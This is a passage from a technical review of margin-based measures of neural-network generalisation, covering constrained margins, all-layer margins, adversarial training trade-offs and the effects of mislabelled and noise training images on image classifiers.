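This experiment is less convincing than the one with 500 digits. Five outputs reveal very little about a network with millions of weights, so almost any measure based on them would miss real differences. The researchers needed such a small training set because random weights would practically never classify hundreds of images correctly.

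### When a larger margin does help

In more ordinary training, larger margins did improve test accuracy. Farhang and colleagues trained two-layer networks on 1,000 correctly labelled MNIST digits in three ways:

- They kept the target margin at 1 and varied the size of the initial weights.
- They kept the initial weights the same size and varied the target, without rescaling the weights during training.
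- They used the full three-step method and varied the target.

The first experiment changes the normalised margin indirectly, by changing the size of the initial weights. If the weights in both layers start three times as large and stay roughly that size, the same target of 1 gives a normalised margin one-ninth as large.

Test accuracy rose with the normalised margin in all three experiments. When the researchers plotted accuracy against the target divided by the product of the Frobenius norms, the three curves nearly coincided. Earlier work had found that very large initial weights can reduce a network's test accuracy to chance. The curves' overlap suggests that large weights do this by making the normalised margin small.

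The third experiment is the best evidence in this literature that the margin can affect generalisation, because it changes only the target margin and keeps the data, architecture and weight norms fixed. But training to a higher target also moves the network further from its random starting point, which may be the real reason for the improvement.

### A model based on random networks

Farhang and colleagues explain the effect with a *Gaussian process*, a probability distribution over functions whose values at any set of points are jointly normal. A very wide network with random weights behaves like a draw from such a distribution. Suppose there are two classes, labelled +1 and −1, and we keep only the random networks whose output on every training image is γ times its label. For these networks, the output on a new image follows a normal distribution with

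mean γ × C₁ and variance σ^(2L) × C₂.

Here σ sets the size of the random weights in each of the L layers. C₁ depends on the training labels and on how similar the new image is to each training image. C₂ depends only on the images. The mean carries the information from the training labels, and the variance is noise left over from the random weights. The ratio γ/σ^L acts as the normalised margin.

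For example, suppose the new image belongs to class +1, C₁ is 0.3, C₂ is 0.36 and σ is 1. The standard deviation is then 0.6.

| γ | Networks averaged | Mean | Standard deviation | Chance of the correct class |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1 | 0.03 | 0.6 | 52% |
| 1 | 1 | 0.3 | 0.6 | 69% |
| 10 | 1 | 3 | 0.6 | over 99.9% |
| 0.1 | 100 | 0.03 | 0.06 | 69% |

One can test the prediction in the last row by averaging the outputs of 100 networks. This divides the noise by ten, so it should help as much as making the margin ten times as large.

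Farhang and colleagues varied the margin by training five-layer networks to separate even digits from odd ones, with targets from 0.001 to 10. Accuracy rose as the target increased and as more networks were averaged, and an average of many small-margin networks was as accurate as a single large-margin network. The curves for trained networks looked very similar to those from the Gaussian process.

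The model also explains the random-label result. When the labels are random, C₁ is as likely to favour the wrong class as the right one, so a larger margin only makes the network more consistent in its wrong answers. The model therefore predicts that margins matter when networks learn from the same data, but not that they can rank networks trained on different labels.

The model also predicts that increasing the margin eventually stops helping, because once the mean is much larger than the noise, a further increase hardly changes any predictions. The model can't explain why one network generalises better than another when both are past that point, or why sampled and trained networks with equal margins differ.

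### What the controlled experiments leave open

These experiments show that a weight-normalised output margin isn't enough to determine test accuracy. This conclusion is harder to extend to the margins used by Jiang et al. (2018), for three reasons.

The experiments are small. Most use fully connected networks and at most 1,500 MNIST digits. The only convolutional networks appear in the five-image comparison, so none of the experiments resembles training a ResNet on all of CIFAR-10.

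Farhang and colleagues also usually gave every training image the same target margin, which reduces the margin distribution to a single value, but the regression of Jiang et al. (2018) depends mostly on the distribution's shape.

Finally, the experiments did not test input or hidden margins. Two networks can have equal output margins and weight norms while their scores change at very different rates around the training images. The twin that reached only 35% had to give random labels to 1,000 digits that resemble the correctly labelled ones. Its scores probably change sharply between similar images, which would make its input margins small. If so, measuring input margins would have identified the worse network, and this would be easy to do on these networks.

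### Training for distance to the boundary

If larger margins reduce the gap, training for them should improve test accuracy. Mouton lists this as one reason to look for measures that predict the gap, since such a measure could be added to the training loss.

Elsayed and colleagues had already designed such a loss for margins at the input and hidden layers. It uses the Taylor estimate of the distance to the decision boundary and a target distance for each chosen layer. With a target of 10, a correctly classified image at a distance of 4 adds 10 − 4 = 6 to the loss. A misclassified image at a distance of 4 adds 10 + 4 = 14. A correctly classified image at a distance of 12 adds nothing. They also kept a small amount of the usual cross-entropy loss, which sped up training.

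The estimated distance is a score difference divided by the length of a gradient. To save memory, Elsayed and colleagues treat the gradient length as a constant when they update the weights. Each update is therefore chosen to increase the score difference, but not to make the scores change more slowly. On MNIST, removing this shortcut made little difference to accuracy.

The loss did enlarge the margins. For a 58-layer network on CIFAR-10, the average estimated distance from a test image to the boundary was about 100, compared with about 70 after ordinary training. Distances also grew at a hidden layer and at the output. But accuracy on ordinary test images hardly changed:

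| Dataset | Cross-entropy | Large-margin loss |
|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 99.4% | 99.4% |
| CIFAR-10 | about 90% | about 90% |
| ImageNet | 78% | 78% |

This is evidence against the claim that moving the boundary further away is enough to improve accuracy. It isn't decisive, because the CIFAR-10 figures are rounded and accuracy could still have differed by a few tenths of a point. The comparison also doesn't include training accuracy, so the generalisation gap may have changed.

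The margin loss helped more when the training labels were noisy or the training set was small. With 80% of the MNIST labels corrupted, the best margin network reached 96.4% accuracy and the ordinary one 93.9%. On CIFAR-10, two of the three margin versions beat cross-entropy by 4 to 10 points across the range of label noise. With only 68 MNIST digits, the gain was about 3.7 points, and with 1% or 5% of CIFAR-10 it was 2.5 points. In all the MNIST tasks, enlarging margins at every layer worked better than enlarging them only at the input.

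The distances may not have caused these gains. Elsayed and colleagues capped the loss to keep training stable, and the cap also limits how much one mislabelled image can change the weights, which alone could help with corrupted labels. The best distance measure also varied. On CIFAR-10, the version based on Euclidean length did well with noisy labels, while the version based on the sum of absolute changes did well with little data.

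The clearest benefit was resistance to adversarial examples. On ImageNet, accuracy under a standard attack rose from 33% to 44%. One would expect this if the boundary is further away.

Much later work on input margins has aimed for this kind of robustness rather than accuracy on ordinary images. *Does simple trump complex?* (Brooks, Davel and Mouton, 2025) compares the loss function from Elsayed and colleagues with a more elaborate successor called DyART. DyART searches for an actual boundary point instead of relying on one Taylor step, and concentrates on the images with the smallest margins. Its designers had noticed that pushing the boundary away from one image can bring it closer to another, which is another reason why a larger average distance need not help every image.

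### A margin across all layers at once

Jiang et al. (2018) measure a separate margin at each layer and combine them in a regression. Wei and Ma (2019), in *Improved Sample Complexities for Deep Networks and Robust Classification*, instead define a single margin for the whole network. It is the size of the smallest combination of changes, made to the outputs of all layers at once, that causes the network to misclassify the example.

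Let h₀ be the input and fᵢ the function that layer i computes. The changed activations are

hᵢ = fᵢ(hᵢ₋₁) + δᵢ × ‖hᵢ₋₁‖.

The *all-layer margin* m is the smallest value of √(‖δ₁‖² + … + ‖δₖ‖²) that causes a mistake, where δᵢ is the change at layer i before scaling. Multiplying each δᵢ by the length of the previous layer's activations balances the sizes of the changes at different layers.

Take a network with one number per layer, where the input is 1, the first layer doubles it, and the second computes 2h − 1. A positive output is correct. The network's output is 3, and with changes at both layers it becomes

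(2 + δ₁)(2 + δ₂) − 1.

Changing one layer alone requires a δ of −1.5 to bring the output to zero. If both layers change, δ₁ = δ₂ = −1 is enough, with a total size of √2, or about 1.41. Small changes at several layers can therefore disrupt a network more easily than the margin at any single layer suggests.

In this example, changing δ₁ has the same effect as changing the first layer's weight from 2 to 2 + δ₁. The same is true of weight matrices in general, so the all-layer margin also measures how far the weights would have to move before the network misclassified the input. Wei and Ma note this connection to sharpness, the property that the best measures in the 2019 comparison were based on.

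They prove that, with high probability, any network with no training errors satisfies

test error ≲ (C₁ + … + Cₖ) / √n × √(average of 1/m²) × log² n + a small term.

The sign ≲ means "at most, up to a constant factor", n is the number of training examples, and Cᵢ measures the complexity of layer i, which typically grows with the size of the layer's weights. This bound adds the layers' complexities, whereas the bound of Bartlett and colleagues multiplies their spectral norms. If five layers each contribute 3, the sum is 15 and the product is 243.

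The sum is possible because altering each layer slightly can't change the all-layer margin m by more than the combined size of the alterations. An output margin can change much more, since later layers may amplify a change made in an earlier one.

But a network that amplifies small changes will also have small all-layer margins, so part of the dependence on depth may move into the 1/m² term. A few difficult examples can also dominate that term. If 99% of the examples have a margin of 1 and the rest have a margin of 0.01, the square root of the average 1/m² is about 10, compared with 1 if every example had a margin of 1.

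Wei and Ma show that, to a first approximation, m is large if the output margin is large at every layer compared with the product of the network's sensitivity at that layer and the length of the activations entering it. This ratio is close to the hidden margin of Jiang et al. (2018), but uses activation length in place of total variance. The layer with the smallest normalised margin matters most.

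### Higher accuracy without a margin measurement

Computing m exactly is probably infeasible, so Wei and Ma try to increase it indirectly. For each batch of images, they find changes to the hidden activations that increase the loss, then update the weights to reduce the loss with those changes applied. The method resembles adversarial training, but it changes the hidden activations instead of the image.

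In practice they find the changes by taking only one small step. The table shows error rates on held-out images for wide ResNets with 16 or 28 layers.

| Dataset and training data | 16 layers, standard / all-layer | 28 layers, standard / all-layer |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, augmented | 4.15% / 3.42% | 3.82% / 3.00% |
| CIFAR-10, no augmentation | 9.59% / 6.74% | 8.28% / 6.47% |
| CIFAR-10, 20% random labels | 9.43% / 6.72% | 8.17% / 6.01% |
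| CIFAR-100, augmented | 20.12% / 19.14% | 18.85% / 17.78% |
| CIFAR-100, no augmentation | 31.94% / 26.09% | 30.04% / 24.67% |

Unlike the loss of Elsayed and colleagues, this method also improves accuracy on ordinary images with standard training data, by about 0.7 to 1.1 points with augmentation and by much more without it. The error of a VGG-19 network fell from 5.66% to 5.06%. Dropout, which disturbs hidden layers at random, helped less even after the researchers tuned it. On CIFAR-100 with 16 layers, though, the difference was only 0.43 points.

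Each figure is the lowest error reached during a single training run, so the smallest differences could be partly luck, but the larger ones are too big and too consistent to be explained by luck.

It is less clear that margins caused the improvement. Wei and Ma don't report whether the all-layer margin grew. Their method makes the network less sensitive to changes in its hidden activations, and it may help for reasons that the margin doesn't capture. Elsayed and colleagues did measure larger distances, but they found no clear gain in accuracy on ordinary images.

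### Newer losses that enlarge output margins

More recent methods have returned to the output margin, which takes much less computation. *PENEX* (Kladny, Schölkopf and Muehlebach, 2025) adapts AdaBoost's exponential loss to neural networks. For each example, the loss is the sum of a term that shrinks exponentially as the correct class's score rises and a penalty that stops the scores from growing without limit. The more badly an example is misclassified, the more it influences training, whereas under cross-entropy that influence levels off. Training therefore concentrates on the hardest examples, as boosting does.

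Kladny and colleagues prove that a low value of the loss limits the share of training examples with small output margins. On image and language tasks with little training data, the loss matched and sometimes beat established regularisation methods. They also describe a 2022 loss by Lyu and colleagues, inspired by the 2018 paper by Jiang et al. This loss penalises margins that differ from their expected value, so it targets the spread of the margin distribution instead of its average.

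*Margin and Consistency Supervision for Calibrated and Robust Vision Models* (Khazem, 2026) separates the effect of a margin term from the rest of the method. The margin term penalises the network when an image's output margin is below 1. A second term, for consistency, penalises the network for changing its predictions when slight noise or blur is added to an image. The results below are for a ConvNeXt-Tiny network pretrained on ImageNet and then trained on CIFAR-100.

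| Training loss | Test accuracy |
|---|---|
| Cross-entropy | 75.53% |
| With the margin term | 75.89% |
| With the consistency term | 76.21% |
| With both | 77.65% |

The margin term alone adds only 0.36 points. In the same paper's ResNet-50 experiments on CIFAR-100, accuracy typically varied by 0.7 to 1.4 points between repeat runs, so a gain this small may be noise. Adding the margin term to the consistency term gives a more convincing 1.44 points. A larger output margin may help only if something else stops the scores from becoming more sensitive to the image. This would fit the difference between output margins and distances.

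Khazem reports that the full method raised the average output margin by 58%, from 2.31 to 3.64, and reduced the sensitivity of the scores to noise by 28%. The paper gives the same two margins for ResNet-50 and ConvNeXt-Tiny, so one of the labels is probably wrong. The averages also come from test images, and misclassified images have negative margins, so part of the increase could be a result of higher accuracy instead of its cause. Training with the margin term alone and measuring margins on the training images would show whether that term enlarged them.

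## Which directions and which training examples make a margin informative

Elsayed and colleagues moved the decision boundary further from the images without clearly improving accuracy, and ranking the PGDL networks by input margin predicted the order of their generalisation gaps only a little better than chance. Both results make sense if the nearest boundary usually lies in a direction along which new images never differ from the training images. Averaging the margin also gives every training image equal weight, although a small margin means something different for a mislabelled photograph than for an image of pure noise.

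### Boundaries that no real image reaches

MNIST digits are centred, so the border pixels are black in every training image and training gives a network no information about how to respond to grey ones. In a fully connected network where black is encoded as zero, the data never change the weights attached to these pixels, which keep their random starting values unless weight decay shrinks them. Changing the border can then shift the scores arbitrarily, and the smallest change that reaches the decision boundary may involve border pixels. But new digits have black borders too, so a nearby boundary in those directions causes no errors on ordinary test images.

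Mouton and colleagues take this example from Stutz and colleagues, who used image generators to model what each class looks like. Stutz and colleagues found that most adversarial examples fall outside the set of plausible images for their class. They regard the rest as ordinary failures to generalise.

The sizes of input margins suggest the same thing. If a network correctly classifies two training images with different labels, a boundary must lie between them, so an image's margin can't exceed its distance to the nearest image with another label. A boundary halfway between the two would give a margin of half that limit. Mouton found that margins on MNIST and CIFAR-10 were roughly a tenth of the limit. The nearest boundary points he displayed for some CIFAR-10 and clothing images looked identical to the originals.

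### The accuracy cost of adversarial training

*Adversarial training* enlarges input margins by finding small changes to each batch of images that increase the loss, then training the network to classify the changed images correctly. This usually lowers accuracy on ordinary test images, whereas it should raise accuracy if larger input margins led to better generalisation.

*VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) compares the accuracy of adversarially trained and normally trained networks on ordinary images. It matches 184 of 186 adversarially trained networks with normally trained ones of the same or a related architecture. The differences below are in percentage points.

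| Images and largest change allowed in training | All matched networks | Exactly the same architecture |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, Euclidean length 0.5 | −3.5 (20 networks) | −4.0 (9) |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 per pixel value | −7.6 (96) | −7.9 (41) |
| CIFAR-100, 8/255 per pixel value | −17.5 (38) | −14.0 (10) |
| ImageNet, 4/255 per pixel value | −8.5 (30) | −8.5 (30) |

Only two networks beat their normally trained counterparts, both by about 0.4 points, and one of them was compared with a related architecture instead of the same one. The first row is the most relevant to input margins because it uses the same Euclidean distance, and it has the smallest drop, though still a clear one.

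These differences only roughly estimate how much adversarial training lowers test accuracy, because the normally trained networks come from other projects with their own training recipes, and some of the adversarially trained ones used extra data. Lower test accuracy also doesn't necessarily mean a larger generalisation gap, because adversarial training can lower training accuracy too. But anyone who used input margins to choose the more accurate network would often choose wrongly in a collection that mixes the two kinds.

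### Whether the trade-off is inherent

For some kinds of data, an accurate classifier provably can't be robust. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) gives an informal version of the theorem, in which many weak features together predict the class very well, but a robust classifier can't use them.

Suppose the classes are +1 and −1, and one feature equals the class 95% of the time. Another 10,000 features are almost pure noise, each with a standard deviation of 1 and a mean of 0.03 times the class. Averaging these weak features reduces the noise to 0.01, so the signal is three times as large as the noise and the average has the right sign about 99.9% of the time. But an adversary who shifts every weak feature by 0.06 in the wrong direction turns an average of 0.03 into −0.03, and the classifier is then wrong about 99.9% of the time. Shifts this small don't change the sign of the strong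 feature, but a classifier that relies on it is right only 95% of the time.

Real images seem to contain features like these. Mouton describes an experiment in which Ilyas and colleagues trained a network only on adversarial examples, which are images changed slightly to alter another network's prediction. They labelled each image with the class that the other network then predicted, and nearly all these labels look wrong to a person. The trained network still did well on ordinary, correctly labelled test images, so the slight changes must have contained patterns that help to predict the class.

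Others blame the training method for the worse generalisation. *Failure Cases Are Better Learned But Boundary Says Sorry* (2025) describes a widely accepted explanation that adversarial training produces more complicated decision boundaries, which generalise worse. If so, better methods or more data should reduce the problem. According to *Sparse Fine-Tuning for Parameter-Efficient Adversarial Training* (2026), extra unlabelled data does improve the trade-off between accuracy and robustness.

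The theorem shows that accuracy and robustness must conflict for some data, but it doesn't show that this is true of photographs. People recognise a cat despite changes they can't see, so it must be possible for a classifier to be both accurate and robust on many photographs. Existing methods for making networks robust still reduce accuracy, so the input margin is an unreliable guide to the generalisation gap.

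### Restricting the search to directions in which the data vary

Mouton and colleagues proposed measuring the distance to the boundary only along directions that matter in the data. Their *constrained margin* uses *principal components*. The first principal component is the direction in which the training images vary most. The second is the direction of greatest variation perpendicular to the first, and so on. To measure a constrained margin:

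1. Find the first m principal components of the training images, p₁ to pₘ, each with length 1.
2. Allow only changes that combine these directions, so that δ = β₁p₁ + … + βₘpₘ.
3. Find the shortest such change that produces a tie between the correct class and another.

The Taylor formula needs only a small modification. Let s be the score difference and g the gradient difference, as before. The condition for a tie, g·δ = −s, becomes

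β₁(g·p₁) + … + βₘ(g·pₘ) = −s.

The components are perpendicular and have length 1, so the length of δ is the length of the list of β values. The earlier argument then applies with g replaced by the list of numbers g·p₁ to g·pₘ:

constrained margin ≈ s / √((g·p₁)² + … + (g·pₘ)²).

The denominator excludes any part of the gradient that points in directions other than the leading components. The border pixels of MNIST have no variance, so they can't contribute to any of these components.

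In the earlier linear example, an input consists of two numbers (a, b). Suppose that b equals 4 in every training example and only a varies, so b plays the part of a border pixel. The first principal component is (1, 0). Now compare two classifiers on the example (3, 4):

| | Classifier A | Classifier B |
|---|---|---|
| Score difference | 3a + 4b − 5 | 4a + 8 |
| Value at (3, 4) | 20 | 20 |
| Gradient | (3, 4) | (4, 0) |
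| Input margin | 20/5 = 4 | 20/4 = 5 |
| Constrained margin | 20/3 ≈ 6.7 | 20/4 = 5 |

B has the larger input margin, but A's nearest boundary point is (0.6, 0.8), and no real example has b = 0.8. When b = 4, A predicts the same class until a falls to about −3.7, while B switches at −2. If new examples of this class have values of a down to −3, A classifies them all correctly and B gets some wrong. The constrained margin correctly ranks A above B.

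To measure the margin more accurately, Mouton and colleagues used the modified DeepFool with quarter steps, moving only in the allowed directions. Keeping pixel values within their valid range matters more here than for input margins because the boundary is further away. On the clothing images of Task 8, ignoring this range lowered Kendall's τ from 0.60 to 0.47.

They chose the number of components by plotting the variance along each one on a logarithmic scale and finding the bend where the curve flattens. This gave only three to eight components per dataset, although most of the images have 3,072 pixel values. They settled on this rule using only Tasks 1 to 5, so Tasks 6 to 9 are a fair test of it. Measuring a network took one or two minutes, and they did not need to choose a layer or correct for its scale.

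### Constrained margins on the PGDL networks

The following τ values come from Mouton, who used DeepFool for all three kinds of margin and ranked networks by their average margin.

| Task | Components | Input margin | First hidden layer | Constrained margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, CIFAR-10 | 5 | −0.16 | 0.64 | 0.81 |
| 2, house numbers | 3 | 0.66 | 0.69 | 0.86 |
| 4, CINIC-10 | 5 | 0.64 | 0.79 | 0.66 |
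| 5, CINIC-10 | 5 | 0.44 | 0.53 | 0.22 |
| 6, flowers | 8 | −0.24 | 0.48 | 0.80 |
| 7, pets | 3 | 0.29 | 0.41 | 0.51 |
| 8, clothing | 4 | −0.19 | −0.02 | 0.60 |
| 9, CIFAR-10, augmented | 5 | 0.07 | 0.71 | 0.81 |
| Average | | 0.19 | 0.53 | 0.66 |

Constrained margins beat hidden margins on six of the eight tasks, even though the hidden margins were measured at the first hidden layer, which was the best choice in hindsight. An average Kendall's τ of 0.66 means that about 83% of pairs of networks are in the right order.

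More exact distances improve the predictions from constrained margins, though they hardly helped ordinary margins. The modified Taylor formula gives an average τ of 0.58 and an average CMI score of 17.6, while DeepFool gives 0.66 and 28.1. This is probably because constrained boundary points are further away, where a linear approximation is less accurate.

The next table compares CMI scores with those of the competition's winning entry and of Schiff and colleagues' measure, which was the previous best on the final tasks.

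| Task | Constrained margin | Winning entry | Schiff and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 39.5 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| 2 | 50.6 | 32.1 | 38.1 |
| 4 | 21.4 | 31.8 | 33.8 |
| 5 | 4.8 | 15.9 | 20.3 |
| 6 | 30.7 | 44.0 | 40.1 |
| 7 | 13.2 | 12.6 | 13.2 |
| 8 | 13.4 | 9.2 | 10.3 |
| 9 | 51.5 | 25.9 | 33.2 |
| Average of Tasks 6 to 9 | 27.2 | 22.9 | 24.2 |

Other margin measures scored far lower on the final tasks than on the earlier ones, but constrained margins fell only from 29.1 to 27.2. Their lead on the final tasks comes entirely from Task 9. Without it, they average 19.1, below the winning entry (21.9) and Schiff and colleagues (21.2). Task 9 uses CIFAR-10, as does Task 1, which helped to shape the method. The comparison also leaves out accuracy on artificial images, which scored higher than constrained margins on the earlier tasks.

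At least on Tasks 1 and 6, the directions with the most variance are the useful ones, and the benefit doesn't come just from using fewer directions. Mouton found that ten randomly chosen components predicted much worse than the first ten on these tasks. On Task 1, sets of later components even ranked the networks backwards. Adding more components to the first ten gradually lowered τ to the level of the ordinary input margin.

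The boundary points also look different. For photographs, the constrained search tended to black out important parts of the image or change its colours. In the clothing images, some items gained faint sleeves and became pullovers or shirts, and a pair of trousers gained the faint shape of a shoe and became an ankle boot.

### Where constrained margins fail

The worst result is on Task 5, whose networks use the same images and type of architecture as those of Task 4 but lack batch normalisation. τ kept rising as Mouton added components, reaching a maximum of 0.40 with 270, whereas the other three development tasks did best with two to five. He couldn't explain this, and someone without test accuracies could not have known that Task 5 needed so many more components.

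Differences in depth can also make margins hard to compare. In Task 1, margin and accuracy are clearly related among networks with two convolutional layers and among networks with six, but the relationship differs between the two groups, so the same margin can correspond to different accuracies. Kendall's τ does not reveal this difference, since it is still 0.79 when only depth changes.

For the other settings, the reliability of constrained margins again depends on the task. When only weight decay changes, their τ is 1.00 on Tasks 6 and 9 but −0.13 on Task 4. When only dropout changes, they clearly improve on output margins, whose rankings were backwards, and on hidden margins, whose rankings were backwards on Task 6. Constrained margins have a τ of at least 0.49 on every task that varies dropout.

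The method also assumes that the directions with high variance are the ones that matter for the class, and Mouton gives an example where this is false. Suppose the first coordinate of an input is 1 for one class and −1 for the other, while the second is random noise with a standard deviation of 10. The perfect boundary is where the first coordinate is zero, so every input margin is 1. But the first principal component points almost exactly along the noise. If its first coordinate is only 0.01, the constrained margin is 1/0.01 = 100. The margin is this large because the search approaches the boundary slowly, not because the classes are well separated. Principal components are computed without the labels, so they can't reveal this problem. The good results on most PGDL tasks suggest that it isn't common with natural images.

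### Mislabelled images and noise images

How informative a margin is depends on the training image. To study this, Theunissen, Mouton and Davel (*The Missing Margin*, 2023) corrupted part of the training data in two ways. In some training sets, they gave images random wrong labels. In others, they kept the labels but replaced the images with random noise that had the same average brightness and spread of pixel values.

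They corrupted 20% of the images in MNIST and 10% in CIFAR-10, and trained networks of many widths without regularisation until nearly all the networks fitted the data. They then measured the margins by searching for the nearest point on the decision boundary instead of using the Taylor formula.

| | Mislabelled images | Noise images |
|---|---|---|
| Their own input margins | small | small |
| Margins of clean images in the same network | much smaller than after clean training | nearly unchanged, except in small MNIST networks |
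| Accuracy on new MNIST images | clearly lower | almost unchanged |
| Accuracy on new CIFAR-10 images | clearly lower | noticeably lower |

When some training images are mislabelled, small margins indicate worse generalisation. If someone labels a picture of a 7 as a 2, the network has to draw a boundary around it in the middle of the other 7s. This reduces the margins of the correctly labelled 7s nearby, and new 7s that fall inside the boundary get the wrong class.

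Distance to the nearest differently labelled image explains only part of the variation in margins. In Mouton's later analysis of networks trained with wrong labels, it accounted for 17% of the variation for the largest MNIST network and 11% for the largest CIFAR-10 network.

The small margins of noise images are harder to explain. In MNIST, these images are very far from every other image, so their margins could be very large, yet they are smaller than those of clean digits. Theunissen and colleagues speculate that once a network has memorised an isolated image, further training does little to move the boundary away from it. New digits never fall near the noise, so a boundary there does not reduce accuracy.

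Theunissen and colleagues conclude that only mislabelled images significantly affect generalisation. This fits MNIST better than CIFAR-10, where noise images also reduced accuracy. They suggest that noise images are closer to real photographs than to digits, so the distinction between harmful and harmless small margins is less clear on CIFAR-10.

### Why an average can mislead

Suppose network A is trained only on clean images, and their average margin is 1.85. Network B is trained on 80% clean images and 20% noise, with an average margin of 2 on the clean images and 0.8 on the noise. B's overall average is 0.8 × 2 + 0.2 × 0.8 = 1.76, so A looks better by overall average margin, even though B keeps the boundary further from the clean images, which are the ones that matter.

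Theunissen and colleagues conclude that average margins are comparable only if the networks have fitted similar proportions of such unusual images. This is a concern for DEMOGEN, where some networks misclassify many training images, which the method drops from the margin distribution. It matters much less for PGDL, where all networks in a task share a training set and each fits at least 99% of it.

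Hidden margins have the same problem. Mouton measured normalised hidden margins with the Taylor formula and found mostly the same order among the types of image. In the CIFAR-10 networks, noise images had even smaller hidden margins than mislabelled ones.

### Counting the examples near the boundary

Another approach is to count the examples with small margins. In *Distribution of Classification Margins*, Banburski, De La Torre and colleagues (2021) trained 100 small convolutional networks to tell cars from birds, using 10,000 CIFAR-10 images. Only the size of the random initial weights varied between training runs. They measured output margins divided by a product of weight norms.

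Networks had higher test error on average when more of their examples had margins within 0.01 of the smallest one. When each network's margins were plotted as a curve from smallest to largest, a larger area under the curve went with lower test error.

The area under the curve is close to an older measure, the average margin. If the margins are 0.1, 0.2 and 0.6, the area is their sum, 0.9, which is three times their average. For networks trained on the same number of images, ranking by the full area is therefore the same as ranking by the average margin. The reported area also involves a margin cut-off of 0.1, which could change some rankings. The count starts from the smallest margin, so a single unusual image can shift it.

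This test is narrow. Farhang and colleagues later found that changing the initial weights alters normalised margins and accuracy together, so the result doesn't show how well either measure would work if dropout or depth changed. The test also averages over groups of networks, which hides how often the measures would rank two individual networks wrongly.

Banburski and colleagues also compared a network trained on true CIFAR-10 labels with one trained on random labels. They took the 100 smallest margins in each and divided their range into ten equal intervals. The lowest interval contained one image for the true labels and 14 for the random ones.

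If the examples near the boundary matter most, it should be possible to discard the rest. Banburski and colleagues trained networks until they fitted all 50,000 images, removed all but the 200 with the smallest margins, and continued training. With the best settings, test accuracy fell by only 0.18 points for a small convolutional network and 0.11 for a larger DenseNet, but with the worst settings it fell by about 25 and 33 points. The networks had already learned from all 50,000 images, so the result doesn't show that 200 are enough to train a network from scratch. Repeating the experiment with 200 randomly chosen images would show how much the small margins matter.

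Chance also partly determines which images lie near the boundary. Two networks that differed only in their random initial weights shared about 60% of their 200 smallest-margin images. An image may therefore have a small margin because of the boundary that one training run happened to produce, rather than because it is unusual in the way the mislabelled and noise images were.

### The interval in a single direction

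*Neural Expansion* (2026) measures how far an input can move in a chosen direction before the predicted class changes, instead of searching for the nearest boundary. It calls this distance the *generalization interval*. The input margin is the shortest of these intervals over all directions, and the constrained margin is the shortest over the directions that the chosen principal components allow.

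The paper proves a lower limit on the interval:

interval ≥ (output margin − δ) / (summed rates at which the class scores change in that direction).

Here δ bounds the error of treating the network as linear. In the example with score difference 3a + 4b − 5, suppose decreasing a by 1 lowers the correct class's score by 1.5 and raises the other by 1.5. These rates sum to 3 and δ is zero, so the interval in that direction is at least 20/3 long, and this bound is exact. A large output margin therefore guarantees a long interval only in directions where the scores change slowly.

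Between the first and fiftieth pass through the data, the average interval of an MNIST network grew from about 7 to 11.5, but it shrank in the directions to which the network's last hidden layer was most sensitive. The input margin depends on the shortest interval, so it could shrink even while most intervals grew. Adversarial changes use these same directions. The five most sensitive directions often contained 80 to 95% of the loss gradient, but typically only 20 to 40% of the difference between two real images.

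The paper also measures the interval from a training image towards a test image that the network puts in the same class. If the prediction never changes along the line between them, the training image "covers" the test image. In trained networks on MNIST and a similar set of clothing images, the training image covered the test image in 88 to 96% of such pairs, compared with 32 to 47% before training. For pairs from different classes, the share after training was about 1%. This last figure is less informative than it looks, because a network that puts two images in different classes has to change its prediction somewhere between them.

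Coverage doesn't show whether a prediction is right. Misclassified test images also had high coverage, but from training images of the wrong class.

To test whether longer intervals improve accuracy, the researchers added a loss term based on the network's prediction at a new point near each training image. They reached this point by moving from the image in a random direction, by 8% of the image's length as a vector. The "expand" version of the term rewards a confident correct prediction there, and the "restrict" version rewards a confident wrong one.

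| | Test accuracy, MNIST | Average interval, MNIST | Test accuracy, clothing | Average interval, clothing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 87.4% | 1.87 | 85.3% | 2.01 |
| Expand | 89.0% | 1.94 | 86.4% | 2.04 |
| Restrict | 75.2% | 1.50 | 77.9% | 1.49 |

The paper interprets this as evidence of a causal effect on generalisation, but the restrict version supports that only weakly. On MNIST its training accuracy was 73.9%, slightly below its test accuracy, so the generalisation gap was about −1 percentage point. The extra term stopped the network from learning the training data, probably because it rewards wrong answers very close to every image.

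The expand version is a fairer test, and its gains were consistent over three runs. But ordinary training reached only 87.4% on MNIST, where Elsayed and colleagues reached 99.4%, so these networks were far from fully trained. The extra term may just have helped them learn faster. It also resembles augmentation with noisy copies of the images, which could improve accuracy for other reasons.

Test accuracy and the average interval also rose together during training, with a correlation of 0.99. This is weak evidence too, because almost anything that improves steadily during training would correlate with accuracy. A stronger test would rank finished networks by their intervals, as Mouton did with constrained margins on PGDL.
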